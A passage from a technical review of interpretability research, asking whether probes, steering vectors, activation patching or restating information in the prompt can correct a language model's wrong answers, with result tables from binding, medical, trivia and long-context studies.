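The probe read phrase boundaries well, yet deleting them did not reduce the model's accuracy. Deleting the broad part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 4. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the deletion reduced the model's accuracy. The random control is essential for interpreting the result for grammatical relations, because deleting them lowered accuracy to 7%, but random deletion also lowered it to 12%.

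Even when this test finds no effect, the model may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. The result also depends on the task. For the results in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, deleting phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than random deletion did.

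The method needs adapting for wrong answers, because a model that is already wrong can't lose accuracy. An experimenter could measure the right answer's logit instead. Suppose that deleting the pairing in the baker trial lowers the logit of "fold", even though the model had answered "scan". The model was then using the pairing, but something else outweighed it. If the logit of "fold" doesn't change, the model ignored the pairing, at least from that layer on. Matsutani and colleagues measured something similar when they erased a model's map of the word grid and recorded how far the right answer's probability fell.

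A probe can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer true/false questions incorrectly. The researchers split the hidden state into thousands of features and ranked them once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 12 of the top 100 features were on both lists. Deleting 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. The difference was smaller when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12% versus 8.5%). Almost all the changes were from "true" to "false", and they did not make the answers more accurate.

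### Effects without a readable answer

A failed probe also doesn't show that a hidden state is unimportant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another, to study image models that count objects. In the middle layers, copying the hidden states at the objects' positions changed the count, though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the same positions, but copying those states had no effect.

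*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a more striking version in language models. It uses steering, which changes a model's output by adding a vector to its hidden state. Nadaf computed the vector by subtracting the model's average hidden state on bare questions from its average on prompts with 15 worked examples, then added it to the hidden state on new questions. The study covered 12 tasks and six models. In 10 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens hardly ever ranked the answer among its top ten tokens at any layer. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name a country's capital, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the logit lens found the answer at most 5.6% of the time at any layer.

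A small neural network, checked against a control with shuffled labels, could read the answer in 5 of the 10 combinations. No decoder that Nadaf tried could read it in the other 5. Without the control, the network would have appeared to succeed on questions about an object's color for all six models. The version trained on shuffled labels did at least as well on those questions, because ten guesses cover most common colors.

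These results do not show that the model was using an answer the decoders could not read. The decoders examined hidden states from runs without steering, in which the model may not have worked out the answer at all. Nadaf's explanation is that the vector acts as an instruction, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. If so, there was no answer yet to read. The scoring was also stricter for the logit lens, which had to find the answer as the very next token, while a steered reply usually counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in its first five tokens. Each task also had fewer than 100 examples, which is not many for training a neural decoder. Still, the results matter for repairing wrong answers, because they establish that when adding a vector produces the right answer, the model need not have held that answer beforehand.

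### The evidence each claim needs

A successful probe, with proper controls, supports only the first claim in this table.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A linear decoder can often read the right answer when the model is wrong | A probe that beats the appropriate baseline on new trials |
| The logits have lost the answer | A decoder of logits and hidden state together that beats a decoder of the logits alone |
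| The model uses the information in this task | Deleting it does more harm than deleting equally many random directions |
| The model ignored it when it answered wrongly | Deleting it on those trials leaves the right answer's logit unchanged, although the same deletion matters on correct trials |

For the baker's task, the second claim has been tested once, with inconclusive results. On the fourth claim, weak evidence suggests that the model did not ignore the pairing. If it had, small changes to the hidden state along the direction that carries the pairing should have had less effect when the model was wrong. According to Ravulapalli and Chadha, the original binding study looked for this reduction but did not find it.

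## Can a wrong answer be corrected from the model's own hidden state?

A program can try to correct a model with the answer that a probe finds, whether or not the model ignored that answer. If the probe returns "fold" and the model writes "scan", the program could push the hidden state towards "fold" or write "baker: fold" into the prompt again. Ravulapalli and colleagues tried both methods on the binding task, and both raised accuracy on average. Several other groups had much less success correcting medical and factual errors by changing hidden states.

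### How steering and patching work

To steer the baker trial, the experimenter first runs the model on many other prompts and records the hidden state at the final colon, always at the same layer. The experimenter then averages the states from prompts whose correct task was "fold", does the same for "scan", and subtracts the "scan" average from the "fold" average. The result is a vector that points from "scan" to "fold". While the model processes the baker's prompt, the experimenter adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state at the same layer and position. The later layers continue from the altered state, and the model writes its answer.

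Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one hidden state with its saved counterpart. If the logit of "Paris" rises and the logit of "Rome" falls, the copied state carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where that information affects the answer.

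If copying a state from a successful run into a failing one restores the right answer, that state was sufficient to produce it. Copying in the other direction can show that the original state was necessary, if replacing it breaks the successful run. The two tests can give different results. For example, when two parts of a model can each supply the answer, breaking one has little effect because the other takes over. A successful patch also doesn't show where the model computed the answer, since the copied state contains the results of all earlier layers.

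Patching can correct an error only if another run contains the right answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas, for example, took the answer from runs in which the model wrote out its reasoning. Most attempts at repair use steering because it needs only a target answer and a vector.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues let the probe choose the target. Let h be the hidden state at the final colon, e the task the model named, and ĉ the task the probe picks from those in the prompt. Let μ stand for the average hidden state of a task over the training trials. They replaced h with

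h + α‖h‖ · (μ_ĉ − μ_e) / ‖μ_ĉ − μ_e‖

The fraction is a unit vector, and α‖h‖ sets how far to move along it. They used α = 0.5, so the added vector is half as long as the hidden state. The formula does not use the trial's correct answer. When the probe agrees with the model, μ_ĉ − μ_e is zero and the program leaves the hidden state unchanged.

The task had six pairs, followed by 256 tokens of code-like filler, and there were 400 test trials per model. Guessing at random among the six listed tasks would be right 17% of the time.

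| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Correct answers kept | Errors repaired by a random vector | Errors repaired with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 93% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 79% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 89% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 79% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 64% | 5% | 94% |
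| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 86% | 2% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 97% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 94% | 18% | 100% |

Accuracy rose on all eight models, by 0.168 on average (95% interval 0.066 to 0.280). The average gain was 0.220 without the last two models, which had few errors to correct.

Random vectors of the same length repaired far fewer errors, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the hidden state. A stricter control would steer towards a randomly chosen task from the prompt. When the model names a wrong task, one of the five others is right, so this control should repair about a fifth as many errors as steering towards the correct task does, which is at most 20% of all errors. Steering towards the probe's choice repaired more than that on every model.

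The correct-label condition measures how much control the chosen layer and position give over the answer. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even the correct label repaired only 18% of the errors, so a perfect probe would have helped little. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct label repaired 94%, which means the probe's mistakes were the main limit.

Those mistakes also made some correct answers wrong. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering fixed about 84 of 272 errors but lost about 46 of 128 correct answers. Stronger steering can make this worse. With α = 2, DeepSeek-Coder kept only 46% of its correct answers, and the gain for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 11 percentage points to 5.

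A second implementation, which used the same layer setting for every model, was less successful. Steering repaired 25% to 59% of errors on four Pythia models, but at most 19% on four other small models. Even when given the correct label, it repaired only 13% to 38% of errors on the non-Pythia models, so the poor result came mainly from where the vector was added.

A program could print the probe's choice without any steering if the only aim were a right answer, so the experiment is more useful as a causal test, which is how Ravulapalli and colleagues treat it. It shows that later layers respond to a change along the direction that separates two tasks, but it doesn't show that the unmodified model uses this direction to answer. Nadaf's experiments showed that a vector can also produce a right answer that no decoder could find beforehand.

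### Writing the probe's answer into the prompt

The second repair combines probing with context management. The program uses the probe to decode a pair from the hidden state, then writes that pair into the prompt just before the question, so the model sees "baker: fold" a second time. The program isn't given the correct pair. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this on six models with eight pairs and 64 filler tokens, three times each. As a control, they wrote a wrong task into the prompt in the same format.

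| Model | Accuracy before | With the probe's pair | With a wrong pair | With the probe's pair, only on suspected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 23% | 48% | 12% | 44% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 22% | 62% | 15% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 28% | 69% | 25% | 70% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 70% | 82% | 57% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 87% | 62% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 94% | 89% | 84% | 91% |

The mean gain in accuracy was 0.205 (95% interval 0.076 to 0.330). Adding a wrong pair lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by 0.096 on average, so the benefit came from the content of the added line, not just its presence. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct was the only model that did not gain, and it lost accuracy in all three runs. It already answered 94% of trials correctly, which left few errors to fix and many correct answers that an occasional probe error could spoil. Adding the pair only when the probe-based error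 detector flagged a trial reduced the loss but did not remove it.

These gains can't be compared directly with those from steering, because the two experiments used different numbers of pairs and different filler. Still, steering repaired a smaller share of DeepSeek-Coder's errors than of any other model's, while the added text raised its accuracy the most. Every layer processes a line in the prompt, so its effect doesn't depend on one layer controlling the answer.

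DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy of 69% is also hard to reconcile with the main probing study, where the probe found the correct task on only 14% of that model's errors. At that rate, accuracy could have reached only about 38%, even if every correct pair had fixed an error and no wrong pair had caused one. The probe in the prompt experiment was probably much better, perhaps because it chose among fewer words. Ravulapalli and colleagues did not keep the trial-by-trial records needed to check this, and they base their causal claim on steering instead.

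The method's results were also less clear outside the artificial task. Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated it with real Python programs, using the probe to supply the final value of a variable. On the model with the clearest result, the probe's value did better than a wrong one (0.49 against 0.33). But wrong values also repaired errors on every model tested, so the content of the added text can't explain the whole benefit here.

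### How repair grows during training

Ravulapalli and Chadha applied the steering method to saved copies of Pythia-1.4B from different stages of its training. It corrected 1.9% of errors early in training and 66.8% at the end. Because steering also made some correct answers wrong, it slightly lowered overall accuracy at step 8,000, from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the final step, 143,000, it raised overall accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

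Two things could have improved. The probe may have picked the correct task more often, or the model may have become easier to push:

share of errors repaired ≈ (share where the probe is right) × (share of those that a correct push repairs)

The approximation leaves out errors that steering towards a wrong task happens to correct. To compare the two factors, they also steered with the correct label using vectors built from the probe's weights instead of average states.

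| Model | Training step | Errors | Repaired with the correct label | Repaired with the probe's answer | Repaired by a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

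On Pythia-1.4B, the effect of intervening with the correct label rose sharply between training steps 1,000 and 8,000 and then changed little. Intervening with the probe's answer became effective later. At step 8,000, it repaired 19% of errors, while the correct label failed to repair 20%. The two interventions are identical whenever the probe is right, so the probe was right on at most 39% of errors at that step. By the end of training, intervening with the probe's answer repaired 64% of errors, so the probe was almost certainly right more often by then.

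Better targets therefore explain at least part of the later growth on this model, but they may not explain the whole trend. The layer that received the vector changed between checkpoints, and on Pythia-6.9B repair with the correct label was still rising late in training. Ravulapalli and Chadha could have separated the two factors by recording, for each error, whether the probe was right and whether each steering attempt worked, but they did not. Even that record would explain only the response to steering, not why the unmodified model answers wrongly.

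### Missed medical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct errors with much more serious consequences. They gave models 400 patient cases. Physicians had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard that needed action, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written replies flagged only 65 hazards, or 45%. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its output.

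The gap between the AUROC and the 45% is overstated. AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases, while 45% is the share of hazards flagged in the replies, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. The 45% is also too low, because the researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed those that advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search found that the model had flagged 73% of the hazards, which reduces the gap to 25 points by the same calculation.

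The probe's score is also weaker evidence of medical knowledge than it looks. A physician wrote half of the cases for the study, and 66% of those were hazards. The other half were real patient messages, and only 6% of those were hazards. A classifier that could only tell which half a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, before the model could have done much reasoning about the case.

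Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of repair:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising hazard-related features in Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a vector at layer 22 of Qwen2.5-7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
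| Adding a vector at layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling-8B computes its answers partly through a list of 33,732 named concepts, which a user can turn up or down. Changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones. For Qwen, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a limited number of features. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and raised the 20 strongest, but no case changed from missed to detected or back. They suggest that later layers compensated. Doubling the strength and changing random features also had no effect, so the intervention may have been too weak to change any answer.

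The last two methods are both steering, although Basu and colleagues call the first activation patching. Each adds to the hidden state the difference between the average state for detected hazards and the average for missed ones. The best result came at the greatest strength, where steering corrected 24% of the missed hazards. At a tenth of that strength, the same vector corrected five missed hazards and lost five detected ones, while a random vector corrected seven and lost seven. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at full strength, but at half strength a random vector lost more hazards than it corrected.

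Even the 24% is uncertain. According to the refined search, the model had already flagged about half of the 79 "missed" hazards, so some corrections may only be changes of wording. The counts also leave out the 256 harmless cases. A vector that made the model more likely to flag any case as hazardous would correct missed hazards but also raise false alarms in those cases.

Steering can also change a model's answers without correcting its reasoning. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), one model's accuracy rose from zero to almost 100% because the steering vector made it write answers in the required format. Another model switched from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction", which left its accuracy unchanged.

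### Trivia answers that steering never corrected

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters and could not correct any wrong answers by changing the models' hidden states. They asked the models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict which answers would be wrong. The probes were only moderately accurate, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73. For each model, the researchers then computed a vector from the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers. They added it at one layer just before the model began its answer, trying six strengths in both directions.

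An exact zero is surprising, since random vectors corrected a few errors in both the binding and the medical studies, presumably because some wrong answers had been close calls. Roy and colleagues also got zero when they let the models choose words partly at random, which should correct some answers even without steering. Their scoring required an exact match with the expected answer, so it may have rejected correct answers in a different form, or the vectors may have disrupted the replies. The result is still evidence that this method doesn't work well, but the true correction rate is probably above zero.

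### A vector for each answer, or one for all

The most important difference between these studies is what the probe identifies. In the binding task, the probe identifies the correct answer, and the vector points towards that answer. Roy and colleagues' probe predicts only whether an answer will be wrong. A vector that is the same for every question can't supply a city's name for one question and a singer's name for the next. It could help only if the model already had the right answer available and just needed a general push towards accuracy.

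Sadeghi and Becker (November 2026) tested that possibility in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They sampled several answers to each factual question and selected errors on questions that the model had answered correctly at least once, which showed that it could produce the right answer. They then steered three models towards a state associated with not knowing the answer. This corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of those errors, while random vectors corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The vector was much better at producing abstentions, raising the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample. Steering thus produced the "unknown" state that the vector represented, which did not include the missing fact.

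Sadeghi and Becker also found that the best vector for probing was never the best for steering. A probe gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary for unrelated reasons, which improves its predictions but turns it away from the line between the two group averages. When they steered towards truthful answers, the best probing vector had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference between averages, while disrupting unrelated text just as much. The use of probing vectors can't explain the failures above, because Roy and colleagues and Basu and colleagues both used differences between averages. And vectors built from probe weights worked well in the binding task, where they repaired 64% of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B's errors. Kirin tried seven ways of steering with a signal of correctness, including three trained ones. None moved the answers in the intended direction, although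 the tests were small.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared fixed and tailored corrections on the same models and questions. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. For each question, they then made the smallest change to the hidden state that brought the two into agreement. Leaving out constant terms, they minimized

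‖h′ − h‖ subject to W_predᵀ h′ = W_knowᵀ h

where the columns of W_know and W_pred hold the weights of the two probes, h is the original state and h′ the altered one. On questions about common misconceptions, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5% when applied at six layers, while a fixed vector reached 62.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 58.8%, 64.1% and 61.1%. With only one layer altered, the tailored method still beat the fixed vector on Llama but not on Qwen.

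This is the best available evidence that tailoring the vector helps, since the task and models stay the same. It also shows that success isn't limited to artificial pairs. But the probes alone were right on 76.3% and 80.1% of these questions, so here too a program would have been right more often if it had simply reported the probe's choice.

### Where the vector goes in, and how long the answer is

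The position of the intervention also matters, since even the correct label could not repair DeepSeek-Coder's errors. A probe may read information well at a layer that does not control the answer. In the medical study, probes scored above 0.95 at every layer, so their accuracy gave almost no guidance on where to intervene. When a repair fails, researchers can tell whether the target or the position was at fault only if they also test the correct label, as the binding study did.

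Adding a single vector may also change too little of what determines the output. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tried to redirect an agent's next action. Adding a vector associated with the intended action worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector. Replacing the whole state across 12 tokens of the agent's reasoning with the state from a run that favored the intended action worked in 20.8% of cases.

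Longer responses add a timing problem. In the binding task, the model writes its one-word answer immediately after the intervention. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Fixed linear steering did not correct these errors even though the final answer was a single option, so a short answer alone is not enough to make steering work. After the model had finished its response, a probe could distinguish these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. At the end of the prompt, it reached only 54.4% on a test where guessing scores 50%. The signal appeared mostly during the reasoning, too late for steering at the start to prevent the mistake.

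Liu tried 29 variants of steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Liu confirmed that the code worked with a separate test, in which steering changed whether the model refused requests. Steering did change 38% to 56% of the answers in the variants that Liu examined closely. A small trained network that altered each hidden state differently raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. Asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points without changing its hidden states.

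Park and colleagues also tested their method on questions without answer options, where Qwen2.5-7B had to write its own answer. Altering one layer raised accuracy on the questions about misconceptions from 41.7% to 44.2%, a slightly larger gain than the same setting produced with answer options (58.8% to 60.6%). On mathematics problems, however, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 49.6% with answer options but fell from 91.6% to 90.7% without them.

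## Does repeating the information in the prompt close the gap?

Repeating a line of a prompt, unlike changing a hidden state, doesn't require access to the model's internals. In small models on binding tasks, repeating the correct pair can raise accuracy from zero to almost 100%. The extra copy may help the model use information it had already encoded, or it may replace information the model had lost.

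### Two tasks with a tempting wrong answer

Karim and colleagues report the most dramatic results, using two binding tasks. In the easier one, the prompt assigns a word to each of two keys, such as "KEY1 = [apple]" and later "KEY2 = [banana]", and asks for KEY1. In the harder one, the prompt gives a single key three values in turn and asks for the first. Filler follows each assignment and ranges from 128 to 2,048 tokens. In the main experiments, the filler also contains 12 scattered copies of the competing wrong value.

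They sorted the errors by which token had the highest logit. If that token was not one of about 50 candidate answers, the model had failed to enter "answer mode". Otherwise, it had chosen the wrong candidate. With 256 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong candidate in 65% of its errors on the easier task and 82% on the harder one.

This split depends heavily on the filler. When the filler repeated a single token instead of the competing value, Qwen2.5-3B got every trial of the easier task wrong at 1,024 tokens, and every error was a failure to enter answer mode. In a third task, the prompt assigns a single value to a single key. With 128 tokens of the same repetitive filler, the right value outscored all other candidates in 99.6% of trials, but the model wrote it in only 6.5%. Restricting the output to the candidate words would have corrected nearly all of these errors without restating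 anything.

### What the probe recovered

Karim and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-3B's final hidden state and scored them on the trials where the model chose a wrong candidate.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on wrong-candidate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 256 | 20% | 74% |
| Easier | 512 | 0% | 39% |
| Harder | 256 | 7% | 35% |
| Harder | 512 | 0% | 12% |

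They compare these figures with the 2% expected from guessing among all 50 candidates. As in the binding study, a fairer baseline is guessing among only the values that the prompt assigns, which would be right half the time on the easier task and a third of the time on the harder one. Only the 74% figure is clearly above this baseline.

Even the 74% doesn't prove that the model had connected "apple" to KEY1. The question always asks for the first value, and the competing value appears a dozen times more often, so a probe could learn to return the rarer word without using the question. The binding study avoided this problem by changing only the queried name. But the low scores are weak evidence that the information was missing, because each probe had about eight training trials per candidate.

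### Which parts of the model matter

To find where the errors arise, the researchers used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in their 256 filler tokens. In each pair, the model answered correctly with random filler and wrongly with filler that contained the competing value. The researchers copied the output of one component at a time from the successful run into the failing run and measured how much this restored the correct value's logit margin over the competing value.

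Each layer has an attention component and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's state separately. Copying attention outputs from late layers often helped. The best single component restored 36% of the lost margin in Gemma-2-2b-it, 23% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 18% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Copying the last layer's MLP output reduced the margin by 19% of the amount lost in Gemma and 20% in Qwen, but slightly increased it in Llama.

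Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention layers restore the correct pair and late MLPs corrupt it. The patching supports the conclusion about attention but not the one about MLPs. If an MLP caused the error, replacing its output with that from a successful run should have helped. In Gemma and Qwen the replacement hurt, which means that the last MLP favored the correct value more in the failing run than in the successful one. That MLP may simply weaken whichever answer is ahead.

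### Restating the correct pair

The restatement test was an oracle condition in which the researchers inserted a short statement of the correct pair every 128 tokens in the filler before the question.

| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Accuracy without copies | Accuracy with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Easier | 512 | 1% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Easier | 1,024 | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harder | 512 | 0.3% | 57% |
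| Qwen2.5-3B | Harder | 1,024 | 0% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Easier | 2,048 | 0% | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Harder | 1,024 | 0.3% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Harder | 2,048 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | Harder | 1,024 | 44% | 97% |

The 99.8% is 399 correct answers out of 400, up from none. The exception is Llama on the harder task at 2,048 tokens. Karim and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer entering answer mode, which restating the information can't fix. That explanation is incomplete, because even with the copies, a wrong candidate outscored the correct one by 1.35 logits on average. Forcing the model to name a candidate would therefore have left many answers wrong.

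Restating the pair helps, but that can't show that the model already had an intact copy, because a model that had completely lost the pair would benefit just as much from reading it again. The probe results also give little reason to think that it did. At 512 tokens on the easier task, the probe found the right value in 39% of the wrong-candidate errors, but restating the pair made the model right 99% of the time. So in most of the trials that restating corrected, the probe had not found the answer. The researchers report no probe results at 1,024 tokens, where the gain was largest.

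Repeating the pair brings the correct value closer to the question, but it also makes that value more frequent, which offsets the 12 copies of the competitor. Karim and colleagues designed two controls, inserting an irrelevant statement in the same format and inserting the wrong pair, but they report only the oracle results. In the binding study, inserting a wrong pair lowered accuracy, so the content of the copy probably matters here too.

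### Is distance the problem?

Karim and colleagues attribute the failures to distance. In their theory, information about the correct value passes through a chain of states, one per filler token, and each step can lose a fixed share of it. Restating the pair restarts the chain. But a transformer doesn't have to relay information this way, because attention can read the pair directly. The theorem that the last hidden state almost always determines the whole prompt also rules out this loss of total information, though the pair may still become harder to use.

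One of their own tests doesn't fit the distance explanation well. In a more natural task, models looked up information in notes and chose among answers in random order. Gemma-2-9b-it scored 33% with no filler and 82% with 2,048 filler tokens, and restating the pair raised both scores to 100%. The distance was already short with no filler, so the copy must have helped in some other way, perhaps by putting the information in an easier form to read. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 60% at 2,048 tokens even with the restated pair, up from 43% without it.

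Repeating the evidence near the question brings it closer but does not shorten the prompt. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested distance and length separately in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They used four kinds of short problem: adding three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and writing Python functions (HumanEval). They split each problem into evidence and a question and put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word and counted only exact copies.

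Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could recite 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, with or without 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, but its accuracy on them fell from 63% to 39% when the essays were added. Finding the text was evidently not its main difficulty. Mistral-7B-Instruct's exact recitations of the same problems fell by 29 percentage points at that length, so failure to retrieve the problems may explain part of its drop in accuracy.

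Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9% to 85%, meaning percentage points. But their detailed results include smaller losses, such as 12.3 points for Llama on GSM8K at 30,000 tokens.

They then replaced the essays with spaces to reduce the distraction. In one example, the prompt stated that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and a question about x3. The model wrote that x2 equals 100, then concluded that it could not calculate x3 because it had no value for x2. As with the agent that booked an insurance step its checklist marked as done, the model's output shows that the information had reached it, so no probe is needed.

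In a stricter test, the researchers blocked attention to the filler. The model could then read only the evidence and the question, but their position numbers were still 30,000 tokens apart. Finally, they put the spaces before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question. The table gives the change in accuracy from the short prompt to 30,000 tokens in each test, in percentage points.

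| Model | Task | Essays between | Spaces between | Blocked filler between | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Adding variables | −85 | −48 | −50 | −20 |
| Llama | GSM8K | −12 | −7 | −20 | −7 |
| Llama | MMLU | −24 | −20 | −21 | −19 |
| Llama | HumanEval | −48 | −32 | −50 | −18 |
| Mistral | Adding variables | −66 | −28 | −34 | −17 |
| Mistral | GSM8K | −34 | −30 | −15 | −8 |
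| Mistral | MMLU | −20 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
| Mistral | HumanEval | −35 | −11 | −8 | −10 |

Blocking the filler was sometimes worse than leaving spaces there, possibly because such gaps never occur in training. The two columns with visible spaces are easier to compare because their prompts differ only in where the spaces go. Moving the evidence next to the question cut Llama's loss on adding variables from 48 points to 20, but hardly changed its loss on MMLU. Distance therefore caused much of the loss on adding variables, while length caused almost all of the loss on MMLU. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table may be noise.

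This largely resolves the conflict between the two studies. Karim and colleagues' models had to copy one word from a fairly short prompt full of competing copies. Restating the pair helped them without shortening the prompt, so length can't have been the main obstacle for them. Du and colleagues' models had to compute an answer from prompts of up to 30,000 tokens. Repeating the information next to the question would presumably recover the loss caused by distance but not the loss caused by length. Neither study tested this directly.

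### Moving the whole question

A study from May 2026 comes closer to such a test. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a school mathematics problem in the middle of a long prompt, at the end, or in both places. Most of the filler consisted of similar problems, either with worked solutions or unanswered. They tested nine models with 50 problems per condition. These are the percentages of correct answers for the four models they also gave a second copy at 64,000 tokens (64K):

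| Model | End, 8K | Middle, 8K | Both, 8K | End, 64K | Middle, 64K | Both, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90 | 4 | 94 | 94 | 0 | 84 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98 | 22 | 98 | 96 | 8 | 96 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 64 | 92 | 90 | 56 | 78 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94 | 40 | 96 | 98 | 92 | 96 |

At 8K, adding a copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within four percentage points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. At 64K, Qwen fell 10 points short of that accuracy and GLM fell 12 points short. Those shortfalls are five and six problems out of 50, which could easily be due to chance. The filler also differed between the two lengths for every model except Qwen, so the table is only weak evidence that copies become less effective in longer prompts.

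Repeating the problem sometimes helped even when the second copy was no closer to the end of the prompt. When the problem appeared twice in the middle at 8K, accuracy rose from 40% to 92% for Kimi and from 22% to 70% for MiMo, but Qwen stayed at 4%. Repetition and nearness to the end can therefore each help, depending on the model.

Competition from the filler problems also matters. Of the wrong answers to problems in the middle, 76% matched the answer to a filler problem, so the model had apparently often solved the wrong problem. The copy at the end may have helped mainly by showing which one to solve. With unrelated prose as filler, MiMo did as well in the middle as at the end at 64K, whereas with worked solutions it lost 88 points. Zhang and colleagues warn that the extra copy changes recency, repetition and prominence together, and they treat it as a diagnostic test rather than a practical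 fix.

Their results also limit how far Du and colleagues' finding applies. None of the nine models lost more than two points between 8K and 64K when the problem appeared only at the end and the filler was worked solutions. But the worked solutions may have helped by serving as examples, and 50 problems are too few to reliably detect a loss like the 7 or 8 points Du and colleagues found on GSM8K with adjacent evidence.

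### Repeating text without knowing the answer

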